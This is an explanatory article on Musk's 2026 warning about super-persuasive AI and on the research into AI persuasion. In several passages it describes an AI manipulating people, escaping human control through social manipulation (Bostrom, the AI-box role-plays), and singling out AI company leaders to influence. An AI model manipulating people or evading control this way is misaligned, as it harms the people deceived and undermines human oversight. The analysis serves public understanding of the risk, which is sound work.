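# Elon Musk's October 2026 warning that super-persuasive superintelligence could "one-shot" people

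## What did Musk write, and what could it mean?

On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk predicted on X, the social network he owns, that many people would be "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences". "I might be one of them," he added. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In video game slang, to one-shot an opponent is to kill them with a single hit. Outside games, it means overcoming a person with a single exposure to something, such as a drug or an idea. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human. Musk seems to have been predicting that AI will become so persuasive that one encounter can overwhelm a person, and that his own money and experience might not protect him.

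Psychologists and political scientists were measuring persuasion long before chatbots existed, and researchers now run the same kind of experiment with an AI as the persuader. How their results bear on Musk's warning depends on what he was claiming, which he did not make clear. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) pointed out that he did not define "one-shotted", give an example of anyone it had happened to, or explicitly identify the intelligences as AI.

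### The time of the post

Some sources date the post to 18 October and others to 19 October, and both are right because of time zones. Musk posted it at 06:35 UTC on 19 October, which was 11:35 pm on 18 October on the American west coast. That time comes from the post's number, which encodes when X created it and appears in a link from the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026).

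No evidence has turned up that Musk was replying to another post or reacting to a news event, either of which might have settled what he meant. EconoTimes and Kommersant both treat the post as standalone, and neither mentions a user he was answering.

### Where "one-shotted" comes from

In a video game, to one-shot an enemy is to kill it with a single hit, so it has no chance to heal, dodge a second hit or learn from the first.

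In machine learning, one-shot learning means learning to recognise a category from a single example, and a one-shot prompt gives a language model one worked example before the real task. Programmers also say that a model "one-shotted" a piece of software when it got the whole thing right at the first attempt. These uses describe what a model does and don't imply harm to anyone. The sense relevant to Musk's post seems to come instead from jokes about drugs, which applied the term to people's minds.

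Know Your Meme's *Oneshotted By A 6D Mesoamerican Ayahuasca Demon* (2024) traces those jokes to 6 March 2023, when an X user called LandsharkRides mocked ordinary people who take ayahuasca, a strong psychedelic, hoping to heal some private trouble and "basically get oneshotted by it". In the joke, a demon rearranges their brains and makes them quit their office jobs and leave their partners. The phrase spread, mostly to mock technology executives who came back from such trips with new personalities. In April 2024 another user predicted that the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had announced a journey to the Amazon, would get his amygdala "one-shot by an Aztec corn demon".

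By 5 October 2024, the slang no longer had to involve a drug. That day, a user described meeting an ordinary person who was in a state close to schizophrenia after merely reading the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. The joke works because a book seems too mild to do this to anyone. It also extends the slang from drugs to ideas, which a chatbot can deliver.

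Musk knew the joke almost two years before his own post. According to Know Your Meme, he quoted the ayahuasca tweet on 10 December 2024.

Dan Brooks later defined the word in *The Atlantic*, in a passage quoted by the blogger Scott, as "to be destroyed and subsequently remade by a single experience". An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *top warning signs your friends are being oneshotted by ai*, applies the word to chatbots. In a comic tone, it describes recognisable people who check their phones before they think, confide in the AI about their health and self-esteem, and defend it when it is wrong. The post also concedes that the word may not always apply literally, since the change "doesn't always occur in one shot" and the friend may have been close to the edge already.

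The slang now describes someone who comes out of a single experience a different person, which is a much bigger change than giving a different answer on a questionnaire.

### Which "super intelligences"?

"Superintelligence" had gained a second meaning three weeks before Musk's post. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. He had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, so only the label changed.

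That category is very wide. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the statute, which covers any machine-based system that can pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This includes a program that suggests films. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a proper definition, and that period had not ended when Musk posted.

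Musk, who was at the White House on the day of the order, took up the new term at once. On 4 October he wrote on X, "No more AI. SI, it's better", as quoted in Open Magazine's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Will Become SpaceXSI After Trump’s AI Renaming Order* (2026). The same day he agreed to a user's suggestion about the name of his AI business and said it would become SpaceXSI. SpaceX had bought xAI in February 2026, and the unit had called itself SpaceXAI since July. Constantin (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* that Musk set no date for the change.

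If Musk was following his own advice two weeks later, "super intelligences" was his new word for AIs, including the chatbots people already had on their phones. His spelling is weak evidence for this reading. He wrote two words, as Trump's order does, while Giella observes that the industry typically writes "superintelligence" as one. But he may have split the term only because he liked the echo of "super persuasive".

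Other signs favour the older and stronger sense. Musk wrote in the future tense, which would be odd if he meant products already on sale, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) took him to be talking about future systems. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a news item copied to an internet forum, reports that Musk wrote on 22 November that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Saying that it had arrived implies that, by then at least, he was using the term for a level of ability that machines had not always had, and not just as a new name for existing software. A forum copy is a weak source, and a remark from November can only hint at what he meant in October, but the stronger sense still looks somewhat more likely. If the remark is genuine, he probably also thought in October that the machines he was worried about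 were not far off.

The interpretation affects what counts as evidence. Experiments can directly test a claim about existing chatbots. If Musk meant something far stronger, those experiments give a starting point, and the rest of the case has to come from trends and from theory about how much further persuasion can go.

### Three things the post could predict

The most modest prediction is (a) that one conversation with an AI will change an opinion or an action. Suppose a woman who means to vote against a new tram line in her town talks to a chatbot about it for ten minutes, then votes in favour the next day. Randomised experiments can test this directly. Large changes in opinion that last for weeks and are matched by changes in behaviour would support the prediction, while small or brief changes would weaken it. To justify the word "super", the AI should also be much more persuasive than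 the best human persuaders, not just more persuasive than a leaflet.

A worse possibility is (b), that a single exposure leaves a person with a lasting belief that others cannot argue them out of. For example, a man might ask a chatbot about his idea concerning gravity one evening, believe by morning that he has overturned physics, and three months later have left his job, still convinced despite his family's arguments. No ethics committee would let researchers try to produce this in volunteers, so the evidence has to come from case reports, chat logs and health records. The strongest case would be a person with no history of mental illness who showed no sign of the belief before the first conversation and still held it after they stopped using the chatbot. Cases that developed over weeks of daily use would count against the "one shot" part of the claim, though they could still be serious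 harms. Some people would have become delusional anyway, so case reports alone cannot show that chatbots raise the number. Showing that would require a comparison with similar people who did not use them.

Asking the people affected may not help much here. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post, Brooks describes the new self that emerges as "objectively gigafried but subjectively happier". "Gigafried" is slang for having a thoroughly scrambled mind, and someone in that state who felt happier would say they were fine.

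Possibility (c) is that people will hand their judgement over to AI. Suppose a student asks a chatbot how to word a difficult message to his sister, then which of two jobs to take, and by the end of the year whether to leave his girlfriend, and does as it suggests. His reliance has grown gradually, without any single answer overpowering him. Reliance alone would not show that he has surrendered his judgement, since people sensibly rely on doctors and satellite navigation. The prediction is well supported if people follow an AI even when it is plainly wrong, do so more the longer they use it, and get worse at deciding without it. If they trust it only where it is reliable and overrule it elsewhere, they have kept their judgement.

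Of the three readings, the lasting grip is probably the closest match to what Musk wrote. It fits the slang best, and Musk had quoted the joke that gave the slang that meaning. The word "persuasive" fits the changed opinion best. The slow surrender of judgement fits his wording worst because it doesn't happen in a single shot, though the LessWrong post shows that people already stretch the slang to cover it. The lasting grip is also the hardest of the three to test, and most of the careful measurement so far concerns the changed opinion.

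### Persuasion, manipulation and how to measure an effect

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation does this by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. If a chatbot convinces a hesitant man to get a flu jab by giving him accurate figures about risk, it has persuaded him. If it invents a clinical trial, or exploits his loneliness so that he agrees just to keep the conversation going, it has manipulated him. Many cases fall in between, such as presenting only true facts but choosing ones that all favour one side.

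Musk's phrase covers both helpful and harmful persuasion. A smoker might quit for good after one frank talk with a doctor, and nobody would call her a victim. The concern is that a sufficiently persuasive AI could instill a false belief just as quickly and lastingly, or change people's minds to serve whoever controls it.

Experiments on persuasion usually start by asking participants how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each participant either to talk with an AI instructed to argue for the statement or to have a control conversation, such as a chat with the same AI about an unrelated subject. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

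Take an invented case. In the persuasion group, average agreement rises from 40 to 52. In the control group it rises from 40 to 41. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes:

(52 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 11 percentage points

The subtraction removes the small drift that occurs when people answer the same question twice, whatever happened in between. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the conversations begin, so the remaining 11 points are due to the persuasion, apart from chance variation.

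An effect of 11 points is an average change, not the percentage of participants who changed their minds. Every participant might have moved up by 11 points, which would leave most of them with roughly the same view. Or about 18 in every 100 might have gone from 40 to 100 while the rest did not move. In the second case, the AI has come close to one-shotting nearly a fifth of the people it talked to. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to compare the spread of individual changes with the spread in the control group, because a few people's answers will change a lot by chance.

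The number also doesn't show how long the change lasts or how the AI caused it. Researchers can measure how long it lasts by asking the same people again later. If after a month the persuasion group in the example were at 46 and the control group still at 41, the effect would have shrunk from 11 points to 5. To find out how the AI changed people's views, researchers have to read the conversations and check the claims in them, since an AI that made up half its facts could score the same 11 points as one that told the truth.

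## How was the post reported, and how does it fit what Musk has said before?

Musk did not define "one-shotted", so journalists reporting his post had to interpret it, and those writing in other languages also had to translate it. As a result, some of them reported a prediction different from his.

### "Defeated" in Russian

Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, published *Люди могут быть "повержены" искусственным интеллектом, считает Маск* (2026) at 10:32 Moscow time, 57 minutes after the post. The title means "People may be 'defeated' by artificial intelligence, Musk believes". *Poverzheny*, the word for "defeated", is rather literary and would suit a beaten army. When RIA quoted the post in full, it added *vraz*, "in one go", which keeps the sense of a single hit that "one-shot" has in video game slang. The headline left out both that adverb and the persuasion, so it warned only that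 people may lose to machines. RIA also reminded readers of fears that AI could escape human control, and of a recent call by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, to slow the development of more powerful models. Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both backed that call.

Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, used the same verb but kept "super-persuasive" in its title, *Маск заявил, что многие люди будут повержены "сверхубедительным" ИИ* (2026). Most of the article is about a piece in the medical journal *The Lancet* on 17 threats to humanity. AI could become one of them by helping someone design a biological weapon, by spreading through critical institutions, or by escaping control altogether. The institutional risks include political deepfakes and blackmail, which are the only items on the list that involve influencing people's minds, and neither requires a superintelligence.

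Life.ru's *Илон Маск предупредил, что многие люди могут быть повержены суперинтеллектом* (2026) also uses the verb, but is the closest of the reports to what Musk wrote. According to the article, he was drawing attention to an AI's ability to persuade people, including those who consider themselves resistant. Musk didn't mention such people, though including them is a fair inference from "I might be one of them".

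Kommersant quoted the post fairly, but its headline said Musk had conceded that AI's abilities would surpass the intelligence of most people, and its opening lines added that a neural network might replace him too. He wrote neither of these things. He was warning that AI could talk people into things, which is different from outperforming them. Neither ability requires the other. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years without changing anyone's politics, and a mediocre advertisement can persuade someone to buy a car they don't need.

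All four Russian outlets also changed his plural "super intelligences" to a single superintelligence. The singular suggests one machine that has yet to arrive, while the plural could include the many chatbots people already use, so Russian readers lost a small clue about which he meant.

### The English and Chinese reports

English-language outlets could keep the word "one-shot". EconoTimes did little more than quote the post and list what Musk had left out. A day later, IBTimes UK mentioned the absence of evidence in its headline. But its summary for search engines and social media describes Musk as "acknowledging no such capability has been demonstrated", which he did not do. An editor seems to have attributed the journalist's caveat to Musk, and someone who saw only the preview would think he had been more careful than he was. The summary also weakens his prediction to a warning that AI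 might "influence" him, as advertisements and friends do to everyone daily.

The most elaborate interpretation came from China, where the portal China.com (中华网) published *马斯克：人类将被AI“一击拿下” 认知劫持的威胁* on 22 October, taken from the technology outlet 新智元. The title means roughly "Musk: AI will take humanity down in one hit; the threat of cognitive hijacking". It translates the gaming slang accurately but changes Musk's "many people" to "humanity".

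According to the article, a superintelligence could draw on all of human history, psychology and sociology to work out a person's weaknesses, mood and values within a second. It would then plant an idea with perfect logic, in a tone that suited the person's state of mind. After one deep exchange, the person would willingly change their position, or even do something they had never intended. The article calls this a "dimensional reduction strike", an expression from Liu Cixin's science fiction that Chinese speakers use for a hopelessly one-sided contest.

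None of this mechanism comes from Musk, and the article offers no evidence for it, but it is quite a reasonable guess at his meaning. It is an extreme version of the modest prediction that one conversation changes an opinion or an action. It leaves open whether the change would last, the point that would distinguish it from the lasting grip.

### Boot loaders, demons and North Korea

Musk has warned about AI since at least 2014, but for most of that time he was not worried about persuasion. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, but that it looked increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do, so the fear was that humans would become superfluous. *Superinteligencias futuras* (Alvy, 2015) quotes the post in Spanish.

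His best-known line, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", dates from the same year. Twelve years later, a technology site made it the quote of the day in Afifi-Sabet (2026), *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*. A demon can tempt people, but the line is usually taken as a warning that we may not be able to control what we summon.

Fortune (2023) reproduces two of Musk's posts from 2017. In August he wrote that AI posed "Vastly more risk than North Korea", and in September that he thought competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. When AI became popular, he called for a pause in its development.

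### The human limbic system

In August 2025 Musk reportedly wrote on X that AI would "one-shot" the human limbic system, the parts of the brain most involved in emotion, motivation and memory. He was discussing how birth rates might be affected by AI companions, chatbot characters designed for emotional or romantic relationships. One worry is that people who fall in love with a chatbot will not look for a partner or have children, but Musk predicted that AI would raise the birth rate.

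If that wording is accurate, the earlier post helps explain the later one more than anything else in his record. He would have been applying the slang to AI fourteen months earlier, in a way close to the drug jokes. In one of those jokes, the victim was a podcaster's amygdala, part of the limbic system. The Russian reports and EconoTimes did not mention the earlier post.

The limbic system also suggests a different mechanism from the perfect logic in 中华网's article. A lonely man who has grown attached to a companion might do what it asks without having lost an argument to it. Experiments that ask people to rate a political statement before and after a debate would largely miss this effect. But Musk's word in October 2026 was "persuasive", which fits an argument at least as well as an infatuation, and he may have meant both.

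### Forecasts and a joke in 2026

In July 2026 Musk gave *The Economist* a forecast that other outlets reported differently. According to Kommersant, he expected AI to do any task better than a human within five years. Life.ru reports him saying that AI will exceed the combined intelligence of humanity in about five years, and that people may lose control of it ten years after that. These thresholds are very different, because an AI could do every job better than any one person and still fall well short of eight billion people working together. iProfesional's *Elon Musk predijo cuándo los humanos perderán el control total* (2026), from the same week, gives five years for AI to surpass human capacity and puts the loss of control in its headline. Life.ru also reports that he foresaw an age of abundance, with more affordable goods and services, after a transition that might be difficult.

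This forecast is about intelligence and control. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September, the subject was closer to extinction, and Musk joked about it. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026), a Turkish report on his "witty reply" to the AI threat, gives his reply as "We're all going to die anyway".

On 10 October, nine days before the post, Musk spoke to a club of Tesla owners. iProfesional's *Elon Musk lanzó una advertencia sobre el futuro de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he had read logs of Grok's reasoning during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and found some of the behaviour worrying. He compared it to the behaviour of a person under extreme pressure. He said that torturing a superintelligence was probably a bad idea because it might want revenge. This worry about hostile AI is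 unusual because it makes the danger depend on how people treat the machine.

The day after the post, Spanish-language outlets ran headlines about other remarks by Musk. Mendoza (2026), in *Una IA un millón de veces más inteligente*, reported his concern about an AI a million times more intelligent than people, and Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) covered his proposal to change the stories told about AI. An AI that much more intelligent than people might be extremely persuasive, but that conclusion needs a further argument.

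His reported announcement on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived also concerns ability. It is hard to reconcile with his forecast four months earlier, in July, that AI would overtake humanity in about five years, unless his expectations had changed a great deal or he was using a lower bar for superintelligence. By early December he was speaking of superintelligence as something still to come. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* reports that he thinks it could exceed the intellect of all humanity, even if there were trillions of people, and that he compared humanity's future to that of small groups of chimpanzees.

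The prediction about worship is at least about what AI will do to human beliefs. It resembles the surrender of judgement, since worshippers tend to obey. But worship does not require persuasion, since people have worshipped things that cannot persuade, such as the sun.

### Has it already happened to him?

Musk made another remark to the Tesla owners that seems directly relevant to "I might be one of them". The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk admits he might be suffering from AI-delusions* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had experienced "AI or SI psychosis probably like half a dozen times" that year. He also admitted to a little "cyber psychosis", then added, "Maybe a lot actually." The A.V. Club took this as a confession that chatbots were feeding him delusions. If that reading is right, the post nine days later would have been partly about himself.

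The context suggests a milder reading. Red Star News's *硅谷热议“赛博精神病”* (2026), a Chinese report on the fashion for "cyber psychosis" in Silicon Valley, notes that Musk had been marvelling at the quality of AI music and video, and at the idea that a machine could have good taste. People in his circle now use the phrase almost as a boast. Guests at a party in May chanted "One, two, three, AI psychosis!" Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, joked in March that he and a third of the chief executives he knew had cyber psychosis. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, has cited AI researchers who took up smoking because they were sure that AI would cure cancer as an example of collective psychosis. They may be the only people in any of this coverage who changed their behaviour because of a belief about AI.

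In December Musk used the phrase again on Tim Pool's podcast, and this time he explained it. RT's *Elon Musk confiesa que sufrió "ciberpsicosis de superinteligencia"* (2026) reports him saying that he had predicted what was coming, but that it was like a punch in the face, which leaves you dazed even when you have seen it coming. According to RIA Novosti's *Маск рассказал, что пережил "киберпсихоз" от ИИ* (2026), the conversation had turned to well-educated people who might feel that their achievements had lost their value and their lives had been wasted once AI gave everyone the same access to resources.

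He describes shock at the pace of progress. That shock does not require an AI to persuade anyone of anything, and the belief behind it, that AI is advancing very fast, is true. He also had six episodes in a year, so he must have recovered at least five times, which counts against the darker interpretation that AI had a lasting hold on him. He may have had these episodes in mind when he wrote that he might be one of the victims, but they are poor evidence that a chatbot can take over a person's mind.

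Only Musk's posts of August 2025 and October 2026 plainly concern AI's power over individual minds. His other statements about AI concern intelligence, war, extinction or loss of control.

### Warning about what he builds

Musk published his warning and advertised Grok on the same day. 中华网's article describes this as a seeming contradiction that hides ambition. Abdullahi writes in *Elon Musk’s ‘AI Nightmares’* that Musk's fears are notable because he is so involved in the AI race himself, with Grok, Tesla's self-driving software and the humanoid robot Optimus. He had done something similar in 2023, when he asked for a pause in AI development and then launched xAI in July. Fortune noted at the time that xAI's website listed Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, and took this as a hint of Musk's concerns.

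A harsher version of the charge is that the warnings are advertising, because a product that might overpower its own maker sounds impressive. The dates count against this as a full explanation. Musk was comparing AI to a demon nine years before he founded xAI and more than a year before he helped found OpenAI. His worry may have been sincere and since become good publicity.

Musk's own defence is that his company should build powerful AI before others do. He made that case in August 2026, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, dismissed his reason as "completely incomprehensible". A coherent argument for going first is that, if somebody will build superintelligence regardless, a worried person who stays out of the race gives up any say in how it turns out. Musk also presents Grok as a "maximum truth-seeking" alternative to other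 models, which would be a reason to prefer his AI to a rival's.

His support for Amodei's call to slow down is consistent with this. A developer can want everyone to slow down together and still refuse to slow down alone. But the argument depends on his AI being safer than its competitors, and on his presence not making the others hurry. Many other developers could make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the race gets faster.

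Truth-seeking is also only a partial answer to this warning. An AI that cared about the truth would be less likely to talk people into falsehoods, which is a substantial benefit. But it could still be wrong, and people it could overwhelm in a single conversation would be unable to notice its mistakes.

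## Why might an AI become far more persuasive than any human?

Musk gave no reasons for his prediction, but others have debated the idea for more than twenty years. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ran role-plays in which he was an AI sealed inside a computer and tried to talk a volunteer into letting it out. He called the results strictly anecdotal evidence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world, including social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of the book, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to act as it wanted. An AI with poor social skills might also improve them if it was good enough at AI research. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds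 the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that only beat the best human debater would fall far short.

Bostrom compared a superintelligence among humans to a human among mice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that more intelligence would bring that much more power. He asked whether a superintelligence might be more like an elephant among mice, which has a far bigger brain than they do but can't get them to do things.

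In an October 2023 post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". If he was right, people could meet an overwhelmingly persuasive AI that was still worse than them at many other things, and what Musk warned about could happen before AI surpassed humans in general intelligence. In 2025, Altman was more worried about AI that persuades people by accident than about AI that sets out to take over, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

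### Where the advantage would come from

An AI could get far more practice than any person. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay based heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, works out how much a developer could buy for $100 million. If it paid people $20 an hour to chat with its AI for ten minutes at a time and then report their opinions, it would get:

(100,000,000 ÷ 20) × 6 = 30 million conversations

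Someone who talked to people for eight hours every day would need about 1,700 years to have that many conversations. After each conversation, training would make the AI slightly more likely to repeat whatever had worked.

A company with real customers might not have to pay test subjects. One commenter on the LessWrong post *My brush with superhuman persuasion* expects a super-persuader to come from something like affiliate marketing, where the seller earns a commission on each purchase. A purchase is also a better sign of success than someone politely saying they're convinced.

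Knowing the individual should also make an AI more persuasive. Two people may oppose the same tram line, one because of the cost and the other because the building work would keep customers away from her shop. Someone writing a leaflet has to guess which worry to address. A chatbot can ask, and one that has talked to the shopkeeper for a year may already know. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who is generally sceptical about persuasive AI, accepts this point. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in early 2024, he supposed that the philosopher Peter Singer would win over many more of his readers if he could talk to each one and answer their objections. How much today's models gain from personal information is a separate question, which can be measured. According to *Levels of superpersuasion*, an undated forum post, sorting people into about a hundred types would probably capture most of the benefit.

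An AI also doesn't get tired or embarrassed. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, his newsletter on AI research, summarises a study in which a model often persuaded people better than humans who were paid to succeed. The researchers suggested that freedom from fatigue and "social hesitations" helped it to mislead people. Clark adds that models can draw on far more knowledge than any one person, so they can also make more compelling false arguments. A human canvasser who hears an unexpected objection on an obscure topic will probably change the subject, but a chatbot can answer at once and sound equally fluent whether or not the answer is true.

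Finally, many copies of an AI can work at the same time. A politician can try a few versions of a speech, whereas a million copies of one model could each try a slightly different approach on a different person. For the copies to learn from each other, an AI company would have to collect the results and train the model on them, but that is routine work. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, points out that an AI that could simulate a person accurately enough could also try many arguments on the simulation first and choose the one that worked best.

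Together these advantages make a good case that AI can become more persuasive than the best human, but they don't show how much more. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a careful child, because extra skill doesn't help once both players avoid mistakes. The objections to super-persuasion are mostly reasons to think that persuasion has a similar limit, or that training won't get an AI near it.

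### Has evolution already found the best tricks?

Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects superhuman mathematics long before superhuman persuasion. Our ancestors' survival and reproduction depended on persuading others, and hardly ever on proving theorems, so the human mind should already be close to as good at persuasion as a mind can get. The same history should have made people hard to manipulate. Barnes accepts that this leaves few easy gains in persuasion, and mentions MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, which had little success but does not seem to have been carefully run.

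The fact that evolution shaped human speech is fairly weak evidence that an AI couldn't become a more skilled persuader. Evolution worked on birds' wings for far longer, and jets still fly faster than birds. Natural selection could only improve speakers who had one body, knew a few hundred people and needed sleep, and an AI has none of these limits.

Mercier's argument is stronger when it is about listeners' resistance to persuasion, but that resistance evolved in a different world. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, compared the problem to food. Our sense of taste guided our ancestors well, but then food scientists invented products such as nacho-cheese crisps. Mercier replied that even now most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10 per cent, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. He agreed that gambling machines manipulate people, but said that they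 exploit different mental mechanisms from the ones we use to judge what others tell us. This concession matters because a companion chatbot could work partly like a gambling machine, by being rewarding to return to, and defences against bad arguments would not help much.

### How would the AI know it had succeeded?

A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, but there is no such test for persuasion. A developer can ask people what they think straight after a chat, but as Barnes notes, this captures a short-term effect, and people may not say what they really believe. If training rewards the answer "I agree", the AI may learn to get that answer without changing people's minds, perhaps by wearing them down until they want to leave. If the AI practised on simulated people instead, the commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion* warns, it would find tricks that work on the simulation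 but fail on humans.

Developers can improve the signal by asking people again a week later, or by recording what they buy or donate. Barnes argues that even a reward based on someone's opinion several days later is much easier to learn from than the results of plans that take years. An AI could also learn a lot about persuasion without practising it, from the vast amount that people have written about each other.

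This reply works well for sales and donations, which happen quickly and leave a record, but less well for beliefs that change a person's whole life. No company rewards its model when a user quits his job to work on a theory of gravity. But companies do record whether users come back. A model that learned to maximise return visits might produce strong attachments, and some false beliefs along with them, without anyone intending it. Altman's worry about accidental persuasion fits this possibility.

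### Mercier and the wary listener

Hugo Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) gives the fullest argument that people are hard to fool. It starts with animal communication, in which senders keep signaling only if they benefit on average, and receivers keep paying attention only if they do too. If listening mostly harmed us, we would have evolved to ignore each other. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, usually ignore a person who helpfully points to something. Humans take in vastly more information from others, and Mercier thinks we can do so safely only because we are good at checking it.

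Mercier calls these checks "open vigilance". People compare a claim with what they already believe, consider whether the source has been reliable and has a reputation to lose, and weigh the argument if there is one. They do change their minds for good reasons. In laboratory studies, people who are sure of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle often give it up when someone shows them why it is wrong. But if they can't check an argument and don't trust its source, they keep their view. Mercier therefore agreed with Wiblin that a flood of slick, untrustworthy AI content would make people more stubborn. He also thinks attention is the main limit on persuasion, since even a brilliantly persuasive book has no effect on people who don't read it.

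There is some evidence that people grow warier of AI persuaders over time. In the study that Clark summarised in 2025, people who faced an AI persuader were persuaded less and less as the experiment went on.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that writers have exaggerated human gullibility but disputes his claim that deception is rare and seldom works. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive, so recognising an AI does not seem to put people on their guard.

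Mercier's own view of what changes minds raises a bigger problem for his optimism. He points to long conversations with someone we have no reason to distrust, who can listen and answer our objections, and says it is hard to imagine how anyone could scale this up. Chatbots do scale it up. They also don't have to attract attention the way a newspaper article does, because users start the conversation themselves. Mercier said in the interview that he did not know much about language models, and his examples were mostly articles, books and videos. His account is convincing about strangers who push a message at us once, but it gives us much less reason to think we would resist an assistant that has already been right about our tax return, our rash and our broken boiler.

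### Beliefs that no words can change

The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *Levels of superpersuasion*, is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. The post similarly argues that an AI could convince you in five minutes that 2 + 2 = 4, but probably not that you should kill your grandmother. An AI that can only send text may be handicapped because it sees little of what is going on in someone's brain and can affect it only through what they read. In the same way, a chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 experimental study, also mentions influential theories that place hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded.

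*Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that people who see the same evidence can rationally move further apart if their background assumptions differ. Suppose a health agency publishes a study finding that a vaccine is safe. A woman who trusts the agency becomes more confident in the vaccine. Her brother thinks the agency is corrupt, so he takes the study as further proof of a cover-up. More studies from the same agency will widen the gap between them.

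The paper also suggests that persuaders can get round this by first bringing the background assumptions closer together. Freeborn and colleagues found support for this pattern in 3,051 debates from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. With the brother, an AI would talk about the agency instead of vaccines, perhaps beginning with a scandal the agency handled honestly. An AI has plenty of time to do this, though it would take longer than one clever sentence.

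An AI need not rely on argument. It could show someone a fake video, threaten to reveal a secret, or become a friend they don't want to disappoint. Cult leaders have led people to do terrible things without much good reasoning. But *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that such power depends heavily on circumstances. Rasputin influenced the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their son, and less vulnerable people saw what was happening and murdered him. According to the post, an AI is unlikely to exceed the charisma of history's most persuasive people, adapted to each of a great many listeners.

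That limit is still alarming. Caplan is probably right about his ten words, but Musk said "many people", not that AI could make anyone do anything. His claim would be true even if most people had firm limits, as long as enough people had a weakness an AI could find.

### When a small advantage is enough

An AI might not have to be irresistible to do enormous damage. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that dictators have taken over whole countries with only human powers of persuasion, in reply to a friend who held that society adapts to new tricks and pushes back. An AI could support many ambitious people at once, drop those who failed, and wait years for a crisis. Or it could concentrate on a few people with unusual power, such as the heads of AI companies, whose models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people.

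Some arithmetic shows why repetition matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A persuader who succeeds only one time in twenty has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts. Doubling the success rate to one in ten raises this to 88%. Neither persuader is close to irresistible, but either will probably get what they want if they need only one success. However, attempts on real people are often not independent. Twenty engineers at the same company talk to each other, and the first to notice something odd can warn the rest or switch the system off. So the friend's point about a society that pushes back still matters, especially where failed attempts are easy to spot.

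Small effects also add up across a population. If an AI persuaded 1% of voters in a tied election of ten million to switch from one candidate to the other, it would create a lead of 200,000 votes. But if both campaigns used equally good AIs, much of the effect might cancel out, so the result depends heavily on who controls the technology and whom it reaches. Robin McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids*, worries that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments" even if AI is only about as persuasive as people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how much it persuades each of them, so reach can matter more than persuasive skill.

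The same research found that AI is already more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. Clark concludes in *Import AI 462* that whoever controls such AI can change society. He also reports the researchers' hope that cheap persuasion might help small charities and people who can't afford a lawyer.

This is probably the best theoretical reason to worry about persuasive AI, because it requires little beyond what already exists. But it is a poor defence of Musk's wording, since moving a wavering voter from one candidate to another is not "one-shotting" them.

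### What each of the three predictions needs

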